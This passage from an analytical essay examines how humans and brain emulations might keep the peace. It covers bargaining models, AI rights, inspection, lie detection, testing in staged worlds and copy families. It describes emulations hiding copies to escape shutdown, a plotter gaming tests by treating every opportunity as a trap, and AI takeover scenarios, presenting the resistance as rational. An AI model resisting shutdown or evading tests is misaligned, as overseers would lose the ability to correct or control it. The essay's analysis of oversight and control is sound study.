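Wars also stay limited because each side can guess where the other will stop. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who must silently choose the same positive number tend to choose 1. Goldstein argues that similar obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons, help armies avoid total war. They work best when both sides have something comparable to lose, and AI systems have no civilians or cities for humans to spare. An emulation would also choose 1, and it would know the custom of sparing civilians. But its data centre might be in a human city, where civilian and military targets would be hard to separate. And an emulation with a recent backup would lose only a few days of memories if it were destroyed,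 so it would have much less to gain from these limits than humans, who have no backups.

### A two-period example

A two-period example with invented numbers can illustrate how much trust peace requires. Everything that humans and emulations might share is worth 1 in each period. Humans would win a conflict now with probability 0.9. If they wait, emulations will multiply and would win a later conflict with probability 0.7. A conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, once, and the winner takes everything from then on.

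If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the full value of the first period, which is 1. In the second period, the emulations could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and would accept no less, so humans could keep at most 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to humans, so they attack.

Both sides would do better under an agreement that gave the emulations 0.2 over the two periods and humans 1.8 than in an early conflict, from which the emulations can expect only 0.1. But nobody could make the emulations keep the agreement once they were strong.

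Now let h be the probability humans assign to the emulations never pressing their advantage. In that case, humans keep everything in both periods, which is worth 2. Peace is then worth 2h + 1.4(1 − h), or 1.4 + 0.6h, which reaches 1.7 when h is 0.5. So it is enough for humans to think, without proof, that the emulations are at least as likely as not to stay harmless.

This assumes that humans get the best deal available in the second period. In Fearon's version the rising side makes the demands, and it leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. For humans that would be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace without trust would then be worth 1.2, and h would have to be at least 0.625.

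Suppose instead that inspectors can hold the emulations' later chance of winning to 0.4. The emulations would then expect 0.3 from fighting, so humans could keep 0.7. Peace would be worth 1.7 to humans, the same as an attack, so they would gain nothing by attacking even if they didn't trust the emulations at all. But there would be no margin for error, and if the emulations got the better end of the later bargain, inspectors would have to hold their chance of winning to 0.2.

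| Emulations' later chance of winning | Trust (h) needed if humans get the best later deal | Trust (h) needed if emulations get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | None | None |

In this example, trust and limits on power can substitute for each other. A government with reliable inspectors does not have to trust the emulations, but one that cannot count them must judge their characters and those of their future copies.

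Harmless emulations in the example want nothing for themselves, so humans give up very little by living in peace with them. Suppose instead that they wanted 0.3 of the second period and would never fight for more. Peace would then be worth 1.4 + 0.3h to humans, who would have to be completely certain of the emulations' goodwill before they stopped wanting to attack. Frightened, selfish humans may be unwilling to give up what even peaceful emulations with ordinary wants would take.

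The example assumes that humans are selfish. If they counted the killing of emulations as a further loss of 0.3 to themselves, an attack would be worth 1.4, no more than peace without trust. The example also assumes that they care about the later period as much as the present one. If they gave it less than 40 per cent as much weight, they would not attack. Other simplifications understate the danger. Hanson points out that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death. If emulations lost nothing by fighting, they would hold out for 0.7 in the second period, and the most humans could expect from peace without trust would fall to 1.3. The example also assumes that everyone knows the odds and that the total to be shared never grows.

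Finally, the bargaining model treats all humans as one side. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to rival states and finds a significant risk of war shortly before one of them develops an AI far more capable than people. A country with a large emulated workforce could similarly alarm its neighbours, even if they thought the emulations were harmless, because they would fear its government.

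### How restriction produces resistance

Emulations have more reason to obey a cap than a total ban. If they fight now, they have a one in ten chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.1. A total ban leaves them with nothing, so they would do better to resist. The cap at 0.4 leaves them 0.3 in the second period, which even selfish emulations should prefer to a war they would probably lose. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give up some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too.

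Suppose a government orders every emulation to shut down. The emulated pharmacist wishes nobody harm, but she wants to go on living, so she hides a copy of herself on a rented server. An official finds the copy and sees that she has deceived the authorities and secretly acquired computing power, as a dangerous emulation would. The government orders stricter searches. The next emulation hears about them and hides sooner, perhaps with several copies and a way to defend them. Each step makes sense to the side that takes it, even if neither side started out hostile.

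*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a similar spiral for AI. Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ even partly from the company's, the company will want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system will have a reason to resist because either would stop it from achieving its goals. If it resists, governments get involved, and each side ends up wanting to disable the other first. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

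With emulations, the inference that officials draw from resistance may be the weakest part of the spiral. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the emulations are harmless. Under a shutdown order, harmless emulations would hide half the time and harmful ones 90 per cent of the time. If she finds a hidden copy, she should lower her estimate to 56 per cent, which is still above the 50 per cent that peace required in the example. But if she forgets that harmless emulations also have a reason to hide, and assumes that only 5 per cent of them would, her estimate falls to 11 per cent and she recommends an attack in response to behaviour that her own order caused.

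If the rules were milder, breaking one would be stronger evidence that an emulation is dangerous, because few harmless emulations would break a rule that let them keep running and burdened them little. Emulations might also persuade humans that they are harmless through tests and costly signals.

Governments could also pause emulations instead of destroying them. A paused emulation loses no memories, and a believable promise to restart it would remove much of its motive to hide. But here the humans have the commitment problem, because a paused emulation can do nothing if the government leaves it in storage.

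### Rights as a route to peace

Salib and Goldstein argue that the way to resolve their dilemma is to give AI systems some of the rights that corporations already have. Threatening the systems with punishment would achieve little, because they already expect to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would not help much on its own either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew stronger, and whatever the systems gained from it, humans would lose.

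Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract can benefit both parties. Humans might, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a deadly cancer. No court could enforce a single contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the destroyed side could not sue. But courts can enforce billions of small agreements, and the prospect of many more means that each side gains more from the other's survival than from its destruction.

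One objection to property rights is that emulations could use their wages to buy hardware and gain power. In the example, a right to work and own property might raise their later chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, undoing the cap that kept the peace. Fearon's example of two gunslingers suggests another difficulty. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave him alone than face him in a gunfight. Fearon points out that repeated dealings cannot restrain them, because the first betrayal kills the victim. Rights can bring peace only if future trade is worth more than a successful attack.

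The example gives a rough idea of how much more, though neither Fearon nor Salib and Goldstein make this calculation. Suppose trade increases the total the two sides can share in the second period, and a war would end the trade and return the total to 1.

| What happens to the gains from trade | Value of the second period needed for peace without trust |
|---|---|
| Humans receive all the gain from avoiding war | 1.3 |
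| The two sides split it evenly | 1.8 |
| Emulations receive all of it | No value is large enough |

If emulations brought anything like the growth Hanson expects, the first two figures would be easy to reach. But emulations might be able to produce just as much without humans. Winning a war would then give them the larger economy, so they would demand more in return for peace. The second period would have to be worth 2 if humans received the whole gain from peace, and about 3.7 if the two sides split it.

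What humans could still offer is therefore crucial. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, which means that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one saves time by leaving some tasks to the other. This guarantees that some trade will be worthwhile but not that it will be worth much, and cheaply copying emulated minds would hold down the price of human work.

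Caplan points out in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a short assessment of the book, that Hanson's retired humans would have no work to offer. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, predicts that faster and cleverer emulations would find a way to take all of these humans' investment income. This lack of work weakens the case for peace through trade, because a conqueror who kills a skilled worker loses her work but can keep the land of a landlord he kills. That leaves Hanson's other argument, that robbing retired humans would damage laws and banks that emulations also need.

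Hanson also makes a case for peace that does not depend on what humans can sell. Short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people, he says, because they know blond people might be next and because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under another group's government, and slaves. He therefore thinks emulations should live and work among ordinary people and use the same banks and markets. He warns against sending them into space, the seas or the attic, and against treating them as property.

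Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a physical state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, with a border that would give both sides an obvious place to stop fighting. This is almost the opposite of Hanson's advice, though Goldstein also suggests citizenship in existing countries, which is closer to Hanson's view. The two proposals address different problems, since separation might limit a war but also make one more likely. For emulations, Hanson's advice looks better at first, while they still have human friends and relatives.

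Hanson's argument depends on ordinary contact between humans and emulations, and whether that contact lasts depends on how fast the emulations run. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a human's one-minute answer would take almost 17 hours. Few friendships would survive that, and Caplan thinks a few emulated generations would be enough to produce the separate identity he fears. At five times human speed, the same answer would take five minutes, which is tedious but bearable. A speed limit would therefore preserve ordinary contact as well as restrain the emulations' power.

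Emulations could be given rights and still be subject to restrictions. Salib and Goldstein regard rights for AI systems as a foundation for legal duties, because a system that owns something has something to lose by breaking the law. An emulated lawyer with a salary, clients and savings would likewise have much to lose if she broke a copying rule. The objection that rights add power is strongest when emulations can use their property to buy unlimited hardware, a problem that a cap on copies or speed addresses directly. Combining rights with such a cap would let emulations work and own property, but would not by itself give them political rights.

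### Computer security and the order of discoveries

Any cap depends on somebody being able to tell who controls which computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, put great weight on this, concluding that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce property rights over processor time, and more likely to destabilise international politics if processor time were easy to steal.

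Fearon's analysis of surprise attacks shows that no division of the spoils is self-enforcing if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Suppose those costs total 0.2 of the value of the spoils, and emulations would win with probability 0.6 if they struck first but only 0.35 if humans did. The gap of 0.25 exceeds the costs, so at least one side would prefer to attack under any agreement. A gap of that size is easy to imagine if a thousand emulations could take over a million poorly protected machines in an afternoon and fill them with copies. If they had to order chips and wait for a factory to deliver them, the gap would probably be much smaller, and humans would have less reason to shut them down first.

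Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war alone. Even in 1914, when leaders greatly overrated the value of attacking first, they did not reason that one side would want to strike whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks such an advantage more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve. Protecting ordinary computers still looks like one of the more useful preparations for emulation, because it reduces the danger without requiring anyone to judge an emulation's character.

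Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same test to openness. If people can secure the computers that run emulations, publishing the methods and software should make the technology safer. If computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. They lean tentatively towards openness. The stakes are unusually high because anyone who stole a saved mind would get a worker as well as software.

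The order of discoveries also matters in their analysis. They think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This agrees with Hanson's view that delay would make the change more abrupt. With less confidence, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since this would increase the initial population of emulations. A larger and more varied population would probably be harder for a single copy family to dominate. Owners would probably also find it harder to edit emulations into obedient tools.

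The advice to hurry has become harder to follow. Processors have improved in the twelve years since Eckersley and Sandberg wrote, and nobody yet knows how to make a human emulation. Only faster progress in scanning and neuroscience could make one possible sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to speeding up that work because researchers would have to build partial emulations first, and AI developers could use them to produce dangerous capabilities long before a whole person was running.

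AI may also arrive before emulations for other reasons. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, concludes that if anyone ever creates whole brain emulations, it will probably be in the distant future, after AI with general human abilities, or both. It adds that AI could bring emulation forward. If AI came first, the first emulations would enter a world where AI systems already did much of the work of attacking and defending computers. Humans who controlled those systems might be stronger than the example assumes, and for longer, so they would have less reason to strike early. If humans had already lost control of the AI systems, those systems would be a more urgent problem than emulations.

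### Small risks over many generations

A bargain that holds at first could still fail later, and fast emulations would test it often. The half per cent risk per generation in Caplan's calculation may be too pessimistic, so suppose it is only 0.1 per cent. At 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 emulated generations of 25 years each would pass in 25 calendar years. The chance of peace through all of them would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one conflict.

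The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that each generation's risk is independent of the last. Suppose humans do not know what kind of society the emulations will form, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it will be completely stable, with no risk of conflict, and a 10 per cent chance that it will be violent, with a one per cent risk of conflict in each generation. The risk in the first generation is still 0.1 per cent on average. But a violent society would almost certainly attack at some point in 1,000 generations, so the total risk is about 10 per cent. After a few hundred peaceful generations, humans could also be fairly confident that the society was stable.

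Caplan expects the risk to grow over time, as emulations feel less and less like humans. If it began at 0.1 per cent and rose by a thousandth each generation, the total risk would be 82 per cent. If institutions instead grew stronger with age and the risk fell by a hundredth each generation, the total would be under 10 per cent. The history of human states offers some support for both patterns, but none of those states had citizens who could live for thousands of years or restart from a backup.

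The other assumption is that risk depends on subjective time. Some causes of conflict would depend on it, such as resentment, changes of leadership and the drift of values between generations. Others would depend on calendar time. Human elections would still come every few years, factories would still need months to build chips, and a robot army could cross the ground only as fast as its machines could move. If only events in the slow physical world could provoke a conflict, running faster would give emulations more time to think about each provocation but would not increase the number of provocations.

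Humans could also reduce the number of emulated generations. If emulations ran at five times human speed, roughly the most that today's chips would allow, only five generations would pass in 25 calendar years. Even on Caplan's assumptions, the chance of a conflict would then be about 0.5 per cent.

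## Tests and signals of harmlessness

In the bargaining example, humans kept the peace if they thought emulations had at least a 50% chance of staying harmless. The easiest way for an emulation to encourage that belief is to say that it is harmless. Most emulations probably would, and many would mean it. But an emulation that planned to seize a power grid would say the same thing, since it would lose nothing by lying and would be switched off if it confessed.

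### Why some acts are more convincing than words

Suppose an official thinks that one emulation in ten is dangerous and asks each one about its intentions. If they all answer that they are harmless, her estimate should stay at one in ten. The answer would be evidence only if dangerous emulations gave it less often than harmless ones. For example, if half of the dangerous ones admitted they were dangerous, only one in 19 of those claiming to be harmless would be lying.

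An act can separate the two groups if it harms a dangerous emulation more than a harmless one. Suppose freedom is worth 100 to any emulation, and the government offers it to those that agree to run at human speed. The emulated pharmacist wants to work alongside people anyway, so she would lose only 20 from the limit and accepts. An emulation that hopes to outthink the police needs speed, so it would lose 150 and refuses. The official can now tell them apart without reading either mind. If both emulations stood to lose the same amount, whether 20 or 150, they would make the same choice and the official could not tell them apart.

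Some signals that work between humans would fail with emulations. Agreeing to ten years of probation means something from a person because it takes up a good part of a working life. An emulation can spend those years in storage without noticing them, so one that was planning harm would readily agree to the same terms. Hidden copies cause a similar problem. An emulation that can secretly run a fast copy on a rented server loses almost nothing when its official copy is slowed down, so a harmful emulation would accept the same speed limit as a harmless one.

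### Inspection, limits and bonds

An emulation could signal harmlessness in a way humans cannot, by letting inspectors read the complete state of its mind at any moment. At first, inspectors would probably not know how to find a hostile plan among trillions of synapses, so they would learn more from ordinary facts, such as which machines the emulation runs on, how many copies exist and whom it contacts.

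Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how two governments that distrust each other could inspect one another. Each supplies copies of a mind it trusts, and these form a joint team that runs inside published software that protects it from tampering. Every member can check what the team sees and raise the alarm alone. All messages are public and too short to hide codes. Operators regularly restore the team to an earlier saved state so that it forgets any military secrets, which addresses the old objection that inspectors are also spies. Humans could police fast emulations the same way, using emulations of people they trust as inspectors.

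Refusing inspection would be weak evidence that an emulation is dangerous. A harmless emulation may not want strangers reading its memories of its marriage. If 10 per cent of emulations are dangerous, and 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 30 per cent of the harmless ones refuse, then three-quarters of those that refuse are harmless.

Limits on copying have a similar weakness. They severely restrict an emulation that wants an army but hardly affect one that wants a quiet life. However, they also severely restrict an honest, ambitious emulation that hopes to found a firm of a thousand copies, and to outsiders that emulation would look much like the one that wants an army.

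A bond is money that an emulation deposits and loses if it breaks a rule. Suppose illegal copying would earn it $1 million, and inspectors catch one offender in ten and take back the gain. The bond would have to exceed $9 million to make the copying unprofitable. If inspectors caught half of them, it would only have to exceed $1 million. Better inspection therefore allows much smaller bonds, which matters if competition has pushed emulations' wages down to the cost of running them.

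A copy family could share a bond. If 10,000 copies each deposited $900, the bond would total $9 million, and all of them would lose money if one broke the rule. Hanson asked in 1994 which copies should be punished for the crimes of any one of them, but did not answer. He observed that a large number of standardised workers might have an advantage in building a reputation. A family whose income depended on its reputation would have reason to control its members even without a bond.

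Relatives would be good at detecting misconduct because they know how the suspect thinks, but they would also have a reason to cover it up, since exposure would cost each of them $900. The law could weaken that incentive by returning the money to families that report their own offenders. Heavier collective penalties would be riskier. If one copy's crime meant shutting down the whole family, the 9,999 innocent copies would also have a reason to resist.

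Bonds do not protect against the gravest crimes. An emulation that expects to overthrow the government also expects to get its deposit back.

### How well people detect lies

An official who did not trust these signals could interview the emulation and judge for herself. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) measured how well this works between humans by combining the results of 206 documents, in which 4,435 people tried to deceive 24,483 others. In a typical experiment, a judge without training or equipment has to say whether a stranger is lying. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

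Suppose the same rates applied to emulations, and 1 per cent of those claiming to be harmless were lying. If an interviewer rejected everyone she disbelieved, she would turn away 39 per cent of the honest ones, and 0.87 per cent of those she accepted would still be liars. Bond and DePaulo point out that people's ability to detect lies ranks slightly above the middle of measured effects in social psychology. It is still far too weak a basis for deciding whether to release a mind that can copy itself.

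A government could not solve the problem by finding gifted interrogators. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis of individual judges by Bond and DePaulo. The best judges scored about 75 per cent, no higher than the luckiest guesser would have, and experienced judges had no advantage.

One reason is that liars give little away. Researchers have checked 158 behaviours that might expose a lie. Most had no connection with lying, and the rest generally had a weak one. People still have firm ideas about what a liar looks like. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports a correlation of 0.59 between how incompetent and how deceptive a speaker seems. An emulation still learning to move a simulated mouth might seem incompetent, and therefore deceptive.

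Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed. They attribute this to a common picture of liars as tormented, since a truthful person who worries about seeming honest can look tormented too. Few speakers would have more at stake than an emulation pleading not to be switched off. If it pleaded very well, its skill might also make listeners distrust it.

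Newer studies have not overcome these limits. Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people which signs they thought revealed a lie, then had them judge true and false autobiographical stories presented as audio, video or transcripts. People with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs rated the true stories slightly higher, but did no better with the false ones. Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024), in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, attribute poor performance partly to people relying too much on their own behaviour as a guide. That habit would be especially misleading when judging an emulated mind, whose situation no human has shared.

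Hanson suggested that emulations would be even harder to read because they might have more direct conscious control over their faces. An emulation's face would be a picture or a machine, and software could remove a guilty twitch before anyone saw it. This is probably true, but it matters less than it seems to. As Bond and DePaulo recount, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued in 1969 that people already control their faces better than any other part of the body, and that the legs and feet are more likely to give a liar away. Judges also do better with lies they can hear than with lies they can only see. An official would therefore lose very little evidence by being unable to rely on the face, even if the loss felt large to her.

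The emulated pharmacist's old colleagues might do better than these judges. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judge already knew the speaker, and most of the lies were small and told during a brief encounter. Someone who had worked beside her for 20 years could compare what she said with what she used to say and do. The comparison would help test only the first claim of harmlessness, that she has no present wish to harm anybody.

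### How well people predict violence

Psychiatrists and courts regularly have to judge whether somebody will become dangerous later. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) reports that they have more than 200 tools for this, and that the rules in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry typically require them to use one. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed 73 samples covering 24,827 people. *A Critical Review of Research Methods* (Pistone, 2012), a critique of that work, argued that psychologists could predict better by also considering personality traits.

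*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), a newer review that Fazel co-authored, covers 50 studies of 36 tools. The studies followed 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries, and most used criminal records to identify who had reoffended. The main measure was the chance that a tool would give a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For violent offences, the four tools with enough good data scored between 0.64 and 0.72.

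Only nine studies reported the tools' accuracy both for people who became violent and for those who did not. The tools caught between 33 and 80 per cent of the first group and correctly cleared between 55 and 85 per cent of the second. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, so even these figures may overstate the tools' accuracy. They advise hospitals not to base the length of a patient's stay on a tool unless independent studies show that it misses few dangerous people.

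H10, the part of a longer questionnaire that covers a person's history, had the highest score, 0.72. The whole questionnaire scored 0.69, a difference too small to mean much. Still, these scores suggest that the scanned person's record would be about as informative as anything an examiner could learn by talking to the emulation.

Emulations would be harder to assess than these patients in other ways. About 12 per cent of people leaving secure psychiatric care are convicted of a violent offence within two years. Candidates for scanning would presumably include far fewer dangerous people, and the rarer the danger, the larger the share of alarms that are false. The studies also do not follow anyone for as long as emulations might live. The longest lasted 16 years, which an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through in under six days.

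### From one test to a million copies

Suppose that 1 per cent of candidates for emulation are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them but fails 10 per cent of the harmless ones. No tool in the review by Ogonah and colleagues did as well. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 90 of them. Of the 9,900 harmless candidates, 990 fail and 8,910 pass. In total, 8,920 candidates pass, of whom 10, or about 0.11 per cent, are dangerous. Of the 1,080 who fail, 990, or 11 in 12, are harmless.

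If a government admitted a million different people who had passed this test, it would admit about 1,100 dangerous ones. If it admitted a million copies of one person who had passed, there would be a 0.11 per cent chance that all of them were dangerous, and otherwise all of them would be safe. The average number of dangerous minds is the same in both cases. Hanson's forecast of a few hundred copy families falls between the two.

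| A million emulations made from | Chance that at least one is dangerous | If so, how many |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.11 per cent | All million |
| 300 people, copied equally | 29 per cent | About 3,300 in each dangerous family |
| A million people | Practically certain | About 1,100 unrelated minds |

Which population is safest depends on what people fear. If one malicious mind could release a deadly virus, a million copies of one person would be much safer than a million strangers. If only a large, united force could defeat humanity, the strangers would be safer, because police could handle 1,100 unrelated criminals among 999,000 law-abiding neighbours. All the figures are better than the even odds that peace required in the bargaining example. But an official who would accept a 0.11 per cent chance that one lodger was dangerous might not accept the same chance that a million copies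 were all dangerous.

Copying also makes more thorough testing affordable. A government that could pay to test a million people for one day each could instead pay to test one person for a million days and then copy her. Shulman proposes exhaustive psychological testing of copies, staged situations, and direct observation of the software. Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who worked on the idea with him, explains in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that operators could test somebody, restart her from the beginning and test her again. The testers could learn from each attempt, but she could not, because she would not remember it.

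A dangerous mind might give itself away in only one staged temptation out of 100. If testers offered 1,000 fresh copies of it a different temptation each, the chance that none would give in would be about one in 23,000. At the 2026 estimate of $40,000 for an hour of emulation, 1,000 one-hour trials would cost $40 million, a small sum for a decision about a million workers. But a harmless person who would do something alarming in one temptation out of 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in the same trials, so the testers would have to decide which lapses to forgive.

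The calculation also assumes that the copies believe their test situations are real. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) compares a mind under test to a prisoner, who may follow the rules in order to be released, without sharing the prison's aims. An emulation would remember having read, before its scan, that people might test emulations in fake worlds, so a clever plotter would treat every opportunity to do harm as a possible trap. Repeating the test would then add little, because the same deception would work each time. The plotter might keep behaving well after its release for fear that the real world was another test, but only while that doubt lasted.

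### Errors, edits and selection after the test

A person's lifelong record shows what the person was like, but the emulation may be slightly different. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals within milliseconds, but they know much less about how connections between neurons change over hours and days. An emulation that gets these slower changes slightly wrong might chat normally at first, then develop different moods and habits while remaining recognisable. A test lasting a few days could miss this, and every copy would have the same mistakes.

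The risk from such errors could easily exceed the risk from the original person. Suppose that evidence from friends and records leaves only a 0.1 per cent chance that the pharmacist was dangerous. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance of an error that changes her personality, and that one such change in ten makes her dangerous. The total risk is then about 0.6 per cent, of which 0.5 percentage points come from the technology, so more testimony from her friends could not lower it much.

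Editing would add to the risk. If each edit had a 0.1 per cent chance of making a safe mind dangerous, 100 edits would raise the chance to nearly 10 per cent. Salamon warns that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start to edit them. Shulman expects competition to push owners into editing. If a change makes workers more productive but also makes some of them unstable, firms that refuse it may lose to firms that take the risk. Retesting after every edit would help, but only if the owner had to pay for it and could not hide the results.

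Engineers could also spoil a test by altering minds until they pass it. Suppose they alter each of the 90 dangerous minds that the test catches, curing half and teaching the other half only to pass. If they also alter the harmless minds that failed, without damaging them, all 10,000 candidates eventually pass and 55 of them are dangerous. That is 0.55 per cent, five times the rate when the minds that failed were excluded.

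Selection can change a population even if no individual mind changes. Suppose the million tested strangers can copy themselves freely, and the dangerous ones make 10 per cent more copies than the rest in each round, perhaps because they are more ambitious. They would outnumber the harmless ones after 72 rounds, or six years at one round a month. If customers and lenders preferred harmless minds, the dangerous ones would become rarer instead, but nothing guarantees that the market would reward kindness. Bostrom (2004) warns in *The Future of Human Evolution* that unchecked evolution could gradually eliminate the kinds of life that people value. A certificate issued before the first round would be weak evidence about the population after the 72nd, so inspectors would have to keep testing samples.

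### Loyal copy families

To deal with drift, Shulman proposes that operators run each copy of a mind that passed the tests for only a short time, then delete it and start a fresh one from the same saved state. Any number of copies could then have the same motives for as long as the family of copies liked. Most people would object to being deleted, so the method works best with a family whose members willingly give up their lives for its shared aims, which Shulman calls a superorganism.

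He thinks suitable people already exist. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A soldier willing to die for her country might also be willing to die a hundred million times, as long as other copies could continue her projects.

A family like this could partly overcome the commitment problem. If the tested mind intends to keep a treaty, and every later copy starts from that mind, the copies in power ten years later will have the same intention. Shulman suggests that such copies could staff a police force that prevents the development of weapons of mass destruction or upholds a liberal constitution, but that they could equally well staff a permanent tyranny.

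Outsiders therefore need to know what the family is loyal to. Shulman imagines a war in which either side could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead with fresh copies as soon as it had captured enough hardware, and might regard the losses as no worse than a normal day's deletions. Its members' readiness to die makes them trustworthy to one another but makes the family more dangerous to everybody else. Neighbours might therefore prefer a family that fought constantly. Hanson noted in 1994 that some copy families might do so while others were very loyal.

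Outsiders who had tested the mind would also have to be sure that the family kept using it. A family that controlled its own saved files could secretly replace them. If humans held the files and carried out the restarts, they would have a much stronger guarantee, but they would also have complete power over the family, which would need some assurance in return.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog, Hanson doubts that families would go this far. A mind that restarts every day cannot build on what it learned yesterday, and copies that have adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one. He thinks that finding and removing differences in values could be expensive, and that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. He argues that contracts, property and trade already produce most of the cooperation Shulman wants, and that emulations could agree to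 the terms of their lives before anyone created them. If Hanson is right, outsiders have less reason to fear disciplined copy families, but they also can't count on a mind staying the same.

### The public case for trusting emulations

Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, has tried to reassure the public. In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, Wong (2024) claims with almost 100 per cent certainty that an emulation will not take over or destroy the world. He argues that emulations would be like us, and that people lose interest in their plans, find it hard to stay angry for more than a few days, and would rather go to the beach than spend a thousand years plotting revenge. He adds that a hundred clones of one person would not suddenly understand nuclear physics, that running millions of them would cost a fortune, and that the electricity and hardware a plotter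 needed would make it light up "like a beacon on the map".

The argument from boredom is the weakest of these. A plotter could save a copy of itself when it was angriest and restart from that copy whenever its enthusiasm faded. Shulman describes the same method for keeping workers at their best. The point about clones is true at first, but a hundred clones could each study a different subject, and a large enough army of them would not need to be cleverer than its enemy.

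The argument from cost is much stronger while an emulation needs 20,000 chips. Wong allows an exception for plotters inside the few largest data centres, but says people watch those centres constantly. This monitoring is less reassuring if the person to worry about is the data centre's owner.

Wong also promises that emulation will be open source and under expert supervision in its early stages. This could become a useful signal if Carboncopies bound itself to the promise, for example by giving outside inspectors the power to stop a project. Otherwise it is only another assurance from a group that wants the technology to succeed. Nothing in the article supports near certainty. Even if nearly everyone prefers the beach, the worked example includes 1 per cent who do not.

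Some people who worry about AI hope that emulations would at least be more trustworthy than artificial systems. Salamon calls them a relatively known quantity that shares human values, although she showed her audience a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the drawbacks. A more sceptical view accompanies the 2026 calculation of running costs. On this view, engineers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and they will have put far more work into designing and testing the model. It is also not obvious that humans are trustworthy, and less obvious that a human would stay trustworthy after waking up as software, since a faulty copy might in effect be drunk or insane.

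The sceptical view is right about inspection, but it leaves out evidence from the person's life before copying. The pharmacist has 40 years of conduct that nobody arranged as a test, whereas a new AI system has no record from before its makers began to shape it. That gives her an advantage on the first claim of harmlessness, provided the copy is accurate. Her advantage is much smaller on the second claim, since owners could edit and select both kinds of mind. On the third, power depends on hardware in either case. Somebody frightened of AI might still refuse to trust either kind of mind.

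### Moral objections to testing

The most informative tests would also be the hardest to justify. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds a mind called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is therefore a generic mind and not an emulation, but the company's methods would work on either. The company lets her believe that she has escaped, offers her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, then wipes her memory and adjusts her brain whenever she chooses badly. It also subjects her to betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

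Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, exploits her work, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her a say in the rules she lives under. Their objection does not require certainty that she is conscious, because they think even a 1 per cent chance that she has interests like a human's would be too high to ignore, given the number of copies and years involved.

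They think the company could not make up for this by giving Emma a pleasant life afterwards. Getting a colleague a pay rise does not entitle anyone to steal $1,000 from her. Besides, the copies that suffer in the tests are often not the ones that survive to enjoy the reward. In the worked example, 990 harmless minds out of 10,000 fail the test. Deleting every mind that fails would kill 11 innocent people for every dangerous one. Storing them would be kinder if someone later restarted them.

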